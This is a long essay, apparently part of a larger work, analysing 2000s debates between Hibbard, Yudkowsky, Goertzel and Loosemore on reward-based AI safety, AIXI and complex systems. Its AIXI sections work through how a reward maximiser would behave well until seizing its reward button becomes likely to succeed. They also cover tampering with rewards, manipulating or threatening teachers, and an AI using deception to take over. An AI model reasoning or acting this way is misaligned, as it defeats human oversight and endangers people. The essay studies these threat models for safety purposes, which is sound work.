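### Mannequins and euphoride

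Durant Schoon, another participant, had asked on 14 May why the AI's values would develop in the right way. He worried that tiny "bliss-bots" might invade people and manipulate their brain chemistry. Hibbard answered two days later that brain chemicals bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. On 29 May Hibbard offered a draft. It required any machine that learns and can perform more than a certain number of operations per second, perhaps 10¹⁵, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard expected a real regulation to be much longer, after many experts had contributed.

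Yudkowsky replied within two hours that "Euphoride", presumably a drug that makes people euphoric, would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would appear to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

One quintillion mannequins would outnumber the six billion people then alive by more than 160 million to one, so averaging happiness wouldn't protect the people. If the AI counted each mannequin as a perfectly happy person, at 10 on the earlier scale, the misery of the whole human race would lower the average by only about a ten-millionth of a point.

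On 30 May Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was describing a machine that merely reacts to stimuli, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind uses a simulation model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. Such a model solves the credit assignment problem of working out which past actions led to a later reward. Hibbard expected the AI's model to equate happiness with a loving family, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never suggested "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

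A simulation model helps with drugs that wear off. Suppose a drug raises people's happiness to 10 for one year and then lowers it to −5 for the next nine, while an ordinary good life keeps it at 6. An AI that looks one year ahead will give them the drug. One that looks ten years ahead will not, because the drug's average is −3.5. But if the drug works for all ten years, its average is 10, and the second AI will choose it too. The model predicts how much reward an action will bring without changing what the AI is rewarded for, so a better model may only help the AI find the mannequins sooner.

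Hibbard had also told Schoon that an AI elaborates its values in the same way that SIAI's design creates subgoals. But if family life and friendship were subgoals, they would matter to the AI only as ways to get the signal, and it would abandon them if it found a better way. Hibbard's marriage is some evidence that a human can start with simple rewards and come to care about a person, but Schoon had asked whether a machine would do the same, and the marriage doesn't show that.

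Hibbard fairly objected that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any values defined by things a machine can sense, and that leaving the values undefined gives a loophole to people with bad motives. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) extended the objection to SIAI's newer account of what a Friendly AI should want. That account assumed the system would recognise human screams but didn't explain how it would recognise emotions reliably when other systems supposedly could not.

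### The tank classifier

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of failure. He asked whether a powerful AI rewarded for human happiness would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", and compared the problem to a story about the US Army.

Yudkowsky told the story in more detail in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees without tanks. The network correctly classified another 100 photos they had kept back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers had missed this because the photos they kept back had the same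 flaw.

In a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a reprint of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2012) said that he could not find a first-hand report of this story and that it might be apocryphal, but that failures of this type were a serious concern in practice. Colin Allen, whose commentary accompanies the reprint, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and found it hardly enlightening. An invented story can still illustrate a kind of mistake, but it is not evidence of how often the mistake occurs.

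On 5 June Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than we do, and smiley-faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they described an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

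Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them as people would want. Any computer can distinguish a smiley-face from a photo of a smiling person because their pixels differ, but the pictures don't determine whether both belong in the category "smile". In his example, an AI learns from three smiles and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car. When it later encounters smiley-faces, it can count them as smiles or not, and either choice fits the examples it learned from.

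Labelled examples can leave open how an AI will classify other pictures. If a picture has four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If people label 12 of the pictures, the other four can still go either way, so 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting fit every label. The AI's choice among these depends on how its program generalises. With realistic pictures, people can label only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

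On 15 June Hibbard replied that people broadly agree about classifications, and agree almost unanimously about what is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with their classifications.

This is a good answer for an AI that is still learning its categories from people, but not for the 2001 proposal, in which simple machines learn to recognise happiness and the builders then hard-wire the result. The superintelligence could know that nobody regards a smiley-face as a happy person and still get its reward from an older component that classifies it as one. The intelligence and the mistake would be in different parts of the machine, so Yudkowsky's assumptions don't contradict each other. He had argued in his message of 6 June that "The AI *is* the code", so it doesn't look over its code and hand it back if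 the code does the wrong thing.

### Refuting an unnamed algorithm

Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and to demonstrate the failure in general. Yudkowsky replied that he meant friendliness, though he also doubted that reinforcement learning was adequate for intelligence. He thought the problem affected all supervised learning and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided it. He wrote that if the choice of algorithm was a mere detail, he could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation issue. He would have liked to criticise AIXI instead, because it was the only proposal precise enough to rule out this kind of defence, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

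Yudkowsky and Hibbard had a similar exchange earlier, in December 2002. Yudkowsky argued that a simple system running on reinforcement would "short out" once it could modify itself, deleting the reinforcement to protect its current goals. Hibbard suspected him of assuming a "non-robust implementation" without a simulation model.

The algorithm does matter here. A system that plans by the goals it has learned so far may well try to keep further reinforcement from changing them. A system that plans to collect future reward has a reason to keep its reward mechanism running, though it may also try to take control of it.

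Hibbard did not name an algorithm because he saw reinforcement learning as a type of problem that many algorithms can solve. He even counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. If human brains are reinforcement learners, as Hibbard believed, then at least one such learner classifies things as humans do. The tank story describes a network that failed to do so. The category is so broad that neither Hibbard's example of the brain nor Yudkowsky's example of the network can establish whether a superintelligent reinforcement learner would share our classifications.

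How much a single counterexample proves depends on what the proposal is meant to achieve. If Hibbard was only suggesting that researchers look for a safe reinforcement learner, they could reject one bad algorithm and try others. But his draft regulation would have allowed any learning algorithm with the right initial reward. Inspectors would have checked designs against that rule, so it could make AI safe only if every algorithm it allowed was safe. One plausible algorithm that complied and still killed everyone would be enough to show that the rule was inadequate.

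The mannequin example was therefore a fair reply to the regulation in 2003, but the smiley-face example was a weaker reply to Hibbard's position by June 2006. By then he claimed that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever.

### Agreement as a second reward

Those newer ideas no longer included hard-wired recognition. Hibbard's 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* had proposed two layers of learning. In the first, the AI learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. In the second, it learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first layer defines it. Hibbard thought this would be safer in a changing world, where people might take on new forms.

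Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the new design and the old one, since tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" could supply the agreement just as smiley-faces could supply the happiness. He was too dismissive, because the new design lets people correct mistakes that the old one would have made permanent. If the young AI classifies a drawing as a happy person, somebody can correct it. But people can correct only the mistakes they see, and a young AI can't yet fill the galaxy with anything. Yudkowsky argued that by the time it can, a vast number of smiley-faces will outweigh everyone's frowns.

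Hibbard's two layers also have a weakness, because those the AI already recognises as human help decide what it will recognise as human next. If it ever accepts as human a mannequin that always agrees with it, the mannequin's agreement will count in later decisions about what is human, and once mannequins outnumber people, their agreement can override people's objections that mannequins are not human.

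Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version. In it, the AI recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, keeps relearning how to do so, gives extra weight to unhappiness, and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and said he needed to move on to other work. He also told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in his own *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct. The chapter kept the 2001 quotation, with a note about the 2004 revision and links to both men's replies.

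### An AI that makes no mistakes

One way to separate the objections is to imagine an AI that has learned exactly what it was supposed to learn, predicts the future accurately, and does whatever brings the most reward. Any objection that still applies to this AI doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Which objections still apply depends on the reward, and Hibbard's description of it changed. In 2001 it came from software trained to recognise happiness in people's expressions. By 2008 he wanted the AI to value people's "long-term life satisfaction".

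| Action | If the reward is the software's output | If the reward is people's actual smiles | If the reward is people's long-term life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making smiling mannequins | Pays if the software counts them | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Wiring people's faces into smiles | Pays if the software counts them | Pays | Does not pay |
| Giving people a lasting euphoric drug | Pays if they look happy | Pays if they smile | Depends on what counts as satisfaction |
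| Killing unhappy people to raise the average | Pays unless the dead count | Pays unless the dead count | Pays unless the dead count |
| Altering people so that they are easier to satisfy | Pays if they look happier | Pays if they smile more | Pays |

The table applies only if the AI can do these things and plans to obtain reward. Hibbard's AI would plan this way, because he described intelligence as predicting the long-term effects of behaviour on one's values. A system that has merely acquired its habits through reward might not pursue reward at all.

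The mannequin and smiley-face examples depend on a fault in the recognition software, so Hibbard was right that they don't refute every version of his idea. Yudkowsky gave a better objection in *Magical Categories*. He granted that an AI might learn exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, but argued that once it was powerful enough it would wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies. This objection applies to any AI that maximises smiles, even if it recognises them accurately. Hibbard could avoid it by rewarding the AI for people's satisfaction instead, but the AI could then alter what satisfies them.

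In the earlier example, nine people were at 8 and one was at −2. Counting the dead at −10 removed the reason to kill the unhappy person. But if the AI can alter that person's brain so that almost anything satisfies them completely, the average rises from 7 to 8.2, and altering all ten people raises it to 10. Giving extra weight to unhappiness, as Hibbard suggested, only gives the AI more reason to alter the unhappy person.

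In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded this point. He wrote that the AI would modify humans to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction, an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He said his new paper superseded the versions he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smiley-faces but considered that argument moot.

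## AIXI as a formal test of claims about AI danger

In 2006 Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could escape any objection by appealing to an algorithm he had not specified. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this problem on the AGI list in 2003 by taking an agent with a complete mathematical definition, Hutter's AIXI, and asking what would happen if people treated it as they planned to treat their own AIs. This method falls between philosophy and engineering because it doesn't require anyone to build a system, but it fixes the design in advance so that nobody can add a missing feature partway through the argument.

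### The action rule

AIXI lives for a fixed number of cycles, *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and its environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. Hutter writes the rule for choosing the action in one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) × {*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ} × Σ(*q*) 2^−ℓ(*q*)

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, taking AIXI's actions as input and producing observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has experienced so far and the possible future it is considering. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The curly brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.

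The alternating sums and maxima define a plan for that whole period. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks out AIXI's best reply. "Arg max" selects the first action of the best plan.

Suppose two programs fit AIXI's experience. In program A, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In program B, which is 12 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 5 and the left button gives nothing. Because B is two bits longer, it has a quarter of A's weight, so A has a probability of 80% and B has 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for pressing left and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right. If it gets nothing, B no longer fits its experience, and AIXI presses left from then on.

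Nobody can run this rule as written, because it covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can identify all the ones that run forever without producing their next output. At best, a computer could keep improving its estimate of the right action, with no way to determine when the estimate was final. Hutter calls AIXI "only limit-computable" for this reason, and regards it as more a theory than an algorithm.

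In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report dated January 2003, Hutter (2007) also defined AIXI-tl, which a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and AIXI-tl accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate the reward. It then takes the action from the accepted program with the highest estimate. Hutter claimed that AIXI-tl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on length and time.

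Running every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps each takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps in every cycle. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but 2^1,000 is about 10^301, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. One contributor to the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* therefore found the work more exciting in theory than in practice. Another estimated that the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon, but gave no calculation.

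### An acid test

In early 2003 Yudkowsky asked Goertzel whether he would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's way of developing AI would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not spotted this himself. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than people.

Goertzel didn't think the test meant much. He hadn't thought very hard about Hutter's AIXI agent, he was writing his emails between more urgent tasks, and his team understood Novamente far better than he understood AIXI.

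Yudkowsky replied that when critics find flaws in "intuitive theories of AI", people can "just handwave them away". He gave the example of Hibbard, who had answered an objection to reinforcement learning by saying that the objection ignored credit assignment. A formalism like AIXI, he argued, provides "an acid test of your intuitions". If Goertzel intuitively approved of AIXI as he did of Novamente, Yudkowsky said he could show that those intuitions were wrong, because AIXI's definition is complete and nobody can promise to add features later. He added that anyone who knew how to create a safe structure in Novamente should be able to see whether AIXI had it.

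Goertzel's answer to the wager was reasonable for someone with a few minutes to spare, but would have been poor after a week of study. AIXI has no network of concepts, so as a test it can't show whether Novamente's Friendliness node would keep its meaning. It is much better suited to showing what a very capable learner would do with a given kind of reward.

Even AIXI leaves its defenders some room for evasion, because program length depends on the programming language, and Hutter's definition allows any "reasonable" one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how much this choice matters. In a contrived language, the shortest programs could describe worlds where AIXI never receives another reward if it stops pressing one particular button. AIXI would then keep pressing it and never collect the evidence that it is not in such a world.

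Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum possible intelligence when measured using a different language. The paper also found that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy. In 2003, a defender could have answered an argument about AIXI by choosing a different language, much as Hibbard appealed to a different algorithm, but would have had to name the language, and critics could then have examined it.

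### Good behaviour until the button is within reach

Yudkowsky had summarised Goertzel's approach as giving a young AI the right feedback on moral questions and reinforcing good behaviour. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but stressed how uncertain he was that it would be enough. To apply the approach to AIXI, suppose trainers hold a button that delivers its reward. The argument that this ends badly goes as follows:

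1. AIXI chooses whatever plan brings the most expected reward. People matter to it only through their effect on that total.
2. At first the trainers control the button, so pleasing them is the best plan, and AIXI pleases them.
3. As AIXI learns, its programs also come to predict what would happen if something other than a trainer pressed the button.
4. While an attempt to seize the button would probably fail, AIXI goes on behaving well.
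5. Once its chance of success is high enough, seizing the button is the better plan. It then pays to stop people from taking the button back.

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose 1,000 cycles remain. The trainers give 0.8 on average, because they like to leave room for improvement, so cooperation is worth 800. A successful seizure brings the full 1,000 and a failed one brings nothing. AIXI will attempt it when

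1,000 × *s* > 800,

where *s* is its estimated chance of success. At *s* = 79% it is a model pupil, and at 81% it attacks. Its goal is the same in both cases, so the trainers could test its behaviour at 79% as often as they liked without seeing the problem. More generous rewards would help a little. If the trainers always gave 1, AIXI would have nothing to gain by taking over unless it thought they might stop. A 10% chance of their switching it off immediately would be enough to make seizure worthwhile at any *s* above 90%.

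Yudkowsky called this pattern "silent catastrophic failure" and told Goertzel a story about it. A programmer believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself only slowly. He builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its interests. It cooperates, as his theory predicts. To teach it why selfish agents cooperate, he also has to teach it about deception. When the AI becomes more intelligent than he expected, it offers to design a better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the solar system into "pure computronium", matter arranged for computing.

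Goertzel agreed that this could clearly happen, but he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough estimate of the probability. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on people's mistakes as well as on the AI, so no one could prove it formally. He added that every human error about AI morality he had met so far would lead to this kind of failure. An important limit of his acid test is that the equation contains no trainers. It can show that AIXI would seize the button, but not how often real trainers would fail to foresee the danger.

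He also claimed, based on his own unpublished theory, that a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. Like the argument about random minds, this claim has little bearing on builders who don't choose at random. AIXI would probably learn much of what such a string contains by predicting what people do and say, but it would have no reason to act on that knowledge except to get reward.

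Hutter was less worried that AIXI would tamper with its reward. He imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, rewarded partly by teachers and partly for the state of its battery and body. He thought hacking the reward, like taking drugs, would probably lead to death and therefore to little reward in the long run. But he expected the robot to manipulate or threaten its teachers for more reward. He listed whether it would be friendly or a killer among the questions to investigate before anyone tried the experiment.

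His comparison with drugs works only if tampering makes the agent neglect itself, as addiction does to people. Because AIXI plans for its whole life, it could fix its reward at the maximum and then carefully maintain its power supply so that the reward continues.

### A game against a copy

Yudkowsky's second argument, which did not concern Friendliness, was that AIXI-tl would fail a challenge that was intuitively fair, physically possible and similar to important real-life situations. Success would be measured only by reward, and he claimed that people could pass using a kind of reasoning that AIXI-tl lacks. If he was right, the challenge was a counterexample to Hutter's claim about AIXI-tl's superiority. Goertzel did not believe him at first.

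Legg guessed that the challenge might be to ask AIXI mathematical questions, including statements like Gödel's that are true but unprovable within a given system, and reward correct answers. He thought this was probably too close to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that such statements show human minds are not computers. Yudkowsky agreed that this was not the challenge. AIXI-tl could learn any method people use to judge such statements, if the method fits within its limits, and he expected it to beat people easily.

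His challenge was to cooperate with a copy of oneself. The simplest version is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player might get 5 and the other 0. An uploaded human (a human mind running on a computer) and AIXI-tl each take the challenge separately, playing against an exact copy of themselves in an identical room.

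The human can reason that the copy will think the same thoughts and reach the same decision. The only possible results are therefore 3 each or 1 each, and the human cooperates.

AIXI-tl would have to predict its copy with one of the programs it considers. Each of these may take at most *t* steps per cycle, but the copy takes about *t* × 2^*l*. With *l* = 1,000, the copy does about 10^301 times as much computing as any program that might represent it. A short program could describe the copy, but it would take far too long to run. The unlimited AIXI has a similar problem, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing another AIXI is not computable.

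If AIXI-tl treats its copy's move as independent of its own, it will defect. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is always more. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

But AIXI-tl may do better if the game is repeated. The copies have identical experiences, so they always make the same move. Once AIXI-tl has tried both moves, the very short program "the other player does whatever I do" fits everything it has seen. This program is wrong about the cause, since the copy isn't reacting to anything, but it predicts every round correctly and makes cooperation the best choice. The simple game can therefore fail as a test, because AIXI-tl can do well without understanding copies.

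A harder version would give the copies different information. Suppose one has a map and the other a list of supplies, and they must choose the same meeting place without communicating. A person with the map can predict her copy's choice by imagining where she would go if she had the list. AIXI-tl has to approximate its copy with programs much too small to simulate it, and its moves no longer match the copy's automatically. It would plausibly earn less reward than the human, though how much less depends on how well a small program can predict a large one.

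Yudkowsky's example does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the theorem compares agents in the same environment. In the example, the human meets another human, while AIXI-tl meets a copy of itself, which does vastly more computing. A defender of Hutter could call this comparison unfair. Yudkowsky's best answer is that both face the same rule, "cooperate with your copy", and that software is easy to copy, so a real AI might face this situation often.

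One LessWrong commenter later objected that for every game that rewards a particular feature of a decision method, there are others where the feature is useless or harmful. This is a fair objection to judging minds by a single game, but one failure is enough to refute a claim of superiority in every situation.

### Putting the agent inside the world

The copy problem reflects a more general feature of AIXI. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a "Cartesian barrier" between the agent's reasoning and the world, through which only perceptions and actions can pass. A computer running AIXI-tl, however, would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage or alter. AIXI can learn that a wire carries its reward, because the wire is part of the world it perceives. But it chooses actions as if it will go on calculating whatever happens to the machine. It might therefore guard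 its reward button but take its own processor apart for materials.

Memory raises the same difficulty. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that theorists usually give agents like AIXI a perfect record of their past, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. The paper shows that in some environments, an agent whose memory can be altered must sometimes act at random to be optimal. AIXI never needs to do this because its memory is always accurate.

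Another approach starts with a given machine. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) discusses Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which defines the best agent as the program that scores highest on average among those the machine can run. This avoids defining a perfect agent that no machine can run. But the definition gives no method for finding the best program, which could be as hard as building AGI in any other way.

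Later theorists also found a way to let idealised agents consider worlds that contain agents like themselves. It relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle too. Agents that learn this way come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. An agent with a perfect model of its copy may still defect, because to cooperate it would also have to treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

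Some newer variants of AIXI can do this in principle, because they predict their own actions along with their perceptions, but they have other problems. In 2025 researchers set out to turn the usual complaints about AIXI as an agent inside its world into exact statements, and to prove that the failures occur in such a variant. The copy challenge thus became a research problem, which is roughly what one would hope for from a formal test. In 2012 Hutter listed two questions as still open: whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having a model of itself, and how it would interact with another AIXI.

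### Later work on tampering

Formal work has mostly supported the argument about the reward button. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that agents like AIXI will find and modify the parts of their environment that produce their reward. A year later, Hibbard, who had defended reinforcement learning against Yudkowsky, described a way to avoid this by having the agent score the world as its own model represents it, instead of scoring the signal it receives.

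Suppose a normal world with contented people scores 0.8, and a world where the agent has seized its reward button and people are miserable scores 0.1. An agent that maximises the reward signal prefers the second world, while an agent that scores its model of the world prefers the first. The builders then have to specify which part of the model represents contented people. AIXI's models are arbitrary programs without labels, and one might describe the world in terms of atoms while another uses a form nobody recognises.

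*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* keeps the reward but limits what the agent can gain by tampering with it. The paper starts from the condition that solving the intended task must bring the agent more reward than anything else it could do. AIXI violates this condition once it can seize the reward button. In the proposed design, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

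The paper proves that, under an assumption about how much memory different models of the room require, such an agent eventually has no incentive to seek power outside it. This leaves a gap, since a powerful agent might do damage while it is still learning. Like AIXI, the agent is also far beyond what any computer could run, though the hope stated in the paper is that it will inform practical designs. Hutter has continued to apply his theory to AI safety. His publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a November 2024 talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI", where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

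### From AIXI to machines that people can build

Goertzel doubted that mathematics would be much use for AGI until it developed alongside practical work, and he thought Legg was more optimistic about learning from theory alone. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a LessWrong post about what would go wrong if AIXI had a body, led to a long discussion that ended with a similar conclusion. One objector accepted several of the facts but doubted that AIXI's way of learning could not discover them. The post's author fell back on two modest claims, that AIXI doesn't quite capture what he was looking for and that building AGI involves more than "building better and better approximations of AIXI".

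The two arguments from 2003 apply to real systems to different degrees. The copy argument depends on AIXI-tl always being much larger than the programs it uses for prediction. A real system may have small models too, but it could run its own program on the copy's inputs, as the person with the map does. AIXI-tl's failure in the challenge is therefore weak evidence about other AIs, and an AI that people can build might do better than the ideal one.

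The button argument requires only a system that compares plans by their expected future reward, can foresee a way to get that reward without people, and has a good enough chance of succeeding. Infinite computing power makes the last condition likely to hold, but a large finite amount might be enough. The argument has little bearing on a program that can't tamper with its reward. Hutter reported that one practical approximation of AIXI learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. No sequence of moves in Pac-Man lets the player rewrite the score, so good behaviour there is no evidence of how an agent would behave if it could.

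AIXI is most useful as an argument against the hope that enough intelligence will make a reward maximiser safe. It predicts as well as its evidence allows and considers consequences to the end of its life, so stupidity and poor credit assignment can't explain its behaviour. Given a sensible programming language and a reward button it can reach, it still takes control of the button. Anyone who expects a real reinforcement learner to behave better has to identify a difference other than intelligence, such as a reward it can't seize or training that produces something other than a reward maximiser. Showing that a working system has that difference is a separate problem, which theorems about AIXI don't solve.

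## Whether a complex system's behaviour can be guaranteed in advance

Trusting an AI's goals before switching it on requires verification, meaning a proof or tight technical argument that the system will stay within stated bounds. People on the mailing lists doubted early on that this was possible. In September 2000, a contributor to the Extropians thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* mocked the idea that people could reliably predict all the properties of something far more intelligent than themselves before building it. Five years later, Richard Loosemore posted a detailed argument for a similar doubt on SL4, based on how systems with many interacting parts behave.

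### Loosemore's argument

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) started with systems made of many simple, roughly similar units. Each unit does a little computing, exchanges messages with others, responds to outside influences and adapts. He wrote that most such systems behave chaotically, and some get stuck in one state soon after they start. A few show large-scale order, and he called these "Complex", capitalised to distinguish them from systems that are merely complicated.

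His second premise was that people often cannot derive this large-scale order from the rules the units follow. His example was Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. None of these rules mentions movement, yet they produce "gliders", groups of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid, and "glider guns" that fire a stream of them. Loosemore argued that no set of equations could take the rules as input and produce a description of every regular form. He meant that no such function exists, not just that it would be hard to find.

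Loosemore then applied this to AI, arguing that designers who specify the parts of a mind, how they interact and how they connect to the world have written "a recipe for Complexity". Yudkowsky and others wanted a mind that reasons by the rules of probability, and Loosemore thought they were assuming that its underlying parts should work that way too. He saw no reason to expect Bayesian parts to produce a Bayesian whole. A system with some well-organised knowledge from its programmers might run well for a while and then gradually stop working. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a flat pattern, which seems to fit if one looks only at a small area.

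A system can be overconfident even when every module in it applies the rules of probability. For example, two modules might look at the same camera image and each correctly conclude that there is an 80% chance of a person in the room, which is odds of 4 to 1. A third module, starting from even odds, might treat the two reports as independent evidence and multiply their odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because both reports came from the same image.

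Loosemore concluded that if AGIs that actually work are Complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be Friendly, though he said other indications of Friendliness were a different matter. The conclusion depends on that "if". In a postscript reproduced in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he said he was not claiming that a full Bayesian AGI *must* be Complex, only that there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be.

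The evidence for those indications was thin. On 8 September Loosemore invented a complex-systems theorist who says his colleagues have studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and never seen one that behaves the same way at the global and local levels. The theorist concludes that a Bayesian AGI with Bayesian parts would be "an utter freak". Loosemore cited no studies. The sample is also probably biased, because people in this field look for systems that surprise them. They don't study pocket calculators as examples of emergence, for instance, because engineers arranged the logic gates to do arithmetic.

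The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that emergence is what happens when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. A program in the business language COBOL feels much less emergent because its programmers supplied the complicated organisation. The design in *Levels of Organization*, where Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes, falls somewhere between the two. Its parts are more varied than the near-identical cells in Life, but they learn and depend on one another. Loosemore expected the trouble to come from the parts that adapt.

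Loosemore later found some support in physics. In a message to the AGI list, he quoted a news report about a team that had found properties "decoupled from the fundamental interactions" of a system. In the same report, a commentator, Barrow, said it was not entirely clear what the results meant for actual finite systems, and Gu, a member of the team, agreed. Every computer is finite, so the result does not show that an AI's behaviour is underivable in Loosemore's strict sense. This may make little practical difference, since a finite calculation can still be far too long for anyone to finish.

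### Epicycles and ellipses

Loosemore also accused the Bayesians of confusing a description of intelligence with the mechanism that produces it. Ptolemy's followers described the planets' motions with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move around other circles, and added more when the fit was poor. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, so a good fit was no evidence that the planets moved that way. Yudkowsky had offered to take any three subtleties of real-world intelligence and describe how AIXI would handle them with infinite computing power. Loosemore thought an astronomer could likewise have offered to describe any planetary motion with infinitely many epicycles.

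In the message Loosemore was replying to, Yudkowsky had already denied that he was describing a mechanism. He wrote that people use Bayesian inference and expected utility "to measure the power of an intelligence". Knowing how to measure aerodynamic lift doesn't tell anyone how to build an aeroplane, but people who can't measure it probably won't build one successfully.

He then turned the astronomical comparison around, in a passage that Loosemore quoted. Ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. Suppose planets move in ellipses, but ellipses take too much computation, so astronomers have to approximate them with epicycles. The astronomers still need to know that the true paths are ellipses, or they can't tell a good approximation from a bad one. In this version, Bayesian reasoning is the ellipse, and the methods that a real mind uses, which need less computation, are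 the epicycles.

Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge of confusion well, because a standard can measure performance without resembling the thing it measures, as a stopwatch does with a runner. But a standard for judging minds doesn't guarantee that a particular mind will meet it. Someone still has to show that the mechanism will keep meeting the standard after it has learned things its designers never saw. Loosemore's argument was about this step, which Yudkowsky's reply leaves out.

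Yudkowsky also demanded one example of a technical understanding from chaos theory that helps people guess specific observable outcomes better than chance. Loosemore answered that chaos theory was a different subject with no relevance to AI, and that his criticism was "at the paradigm level", so producing an equation would miss the point. He was partly right. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether every program will stop, without predicting what any particular program will do. But Loosemore was reporting a trend rather than offering a proof, and people usually come to trust a trend because it has predicted something.

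Loosemore issued his own challenge, asking to see a working system that forms new abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, without any component likely to make it Complex. Nobody could show him one. Yudkowsky admitted that he might one day study complexity theory and slap his forehead for not having done it sooner. Loosemore later published versions of the critique in 2007 and 2011.

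### Wilson's narrower guarantee

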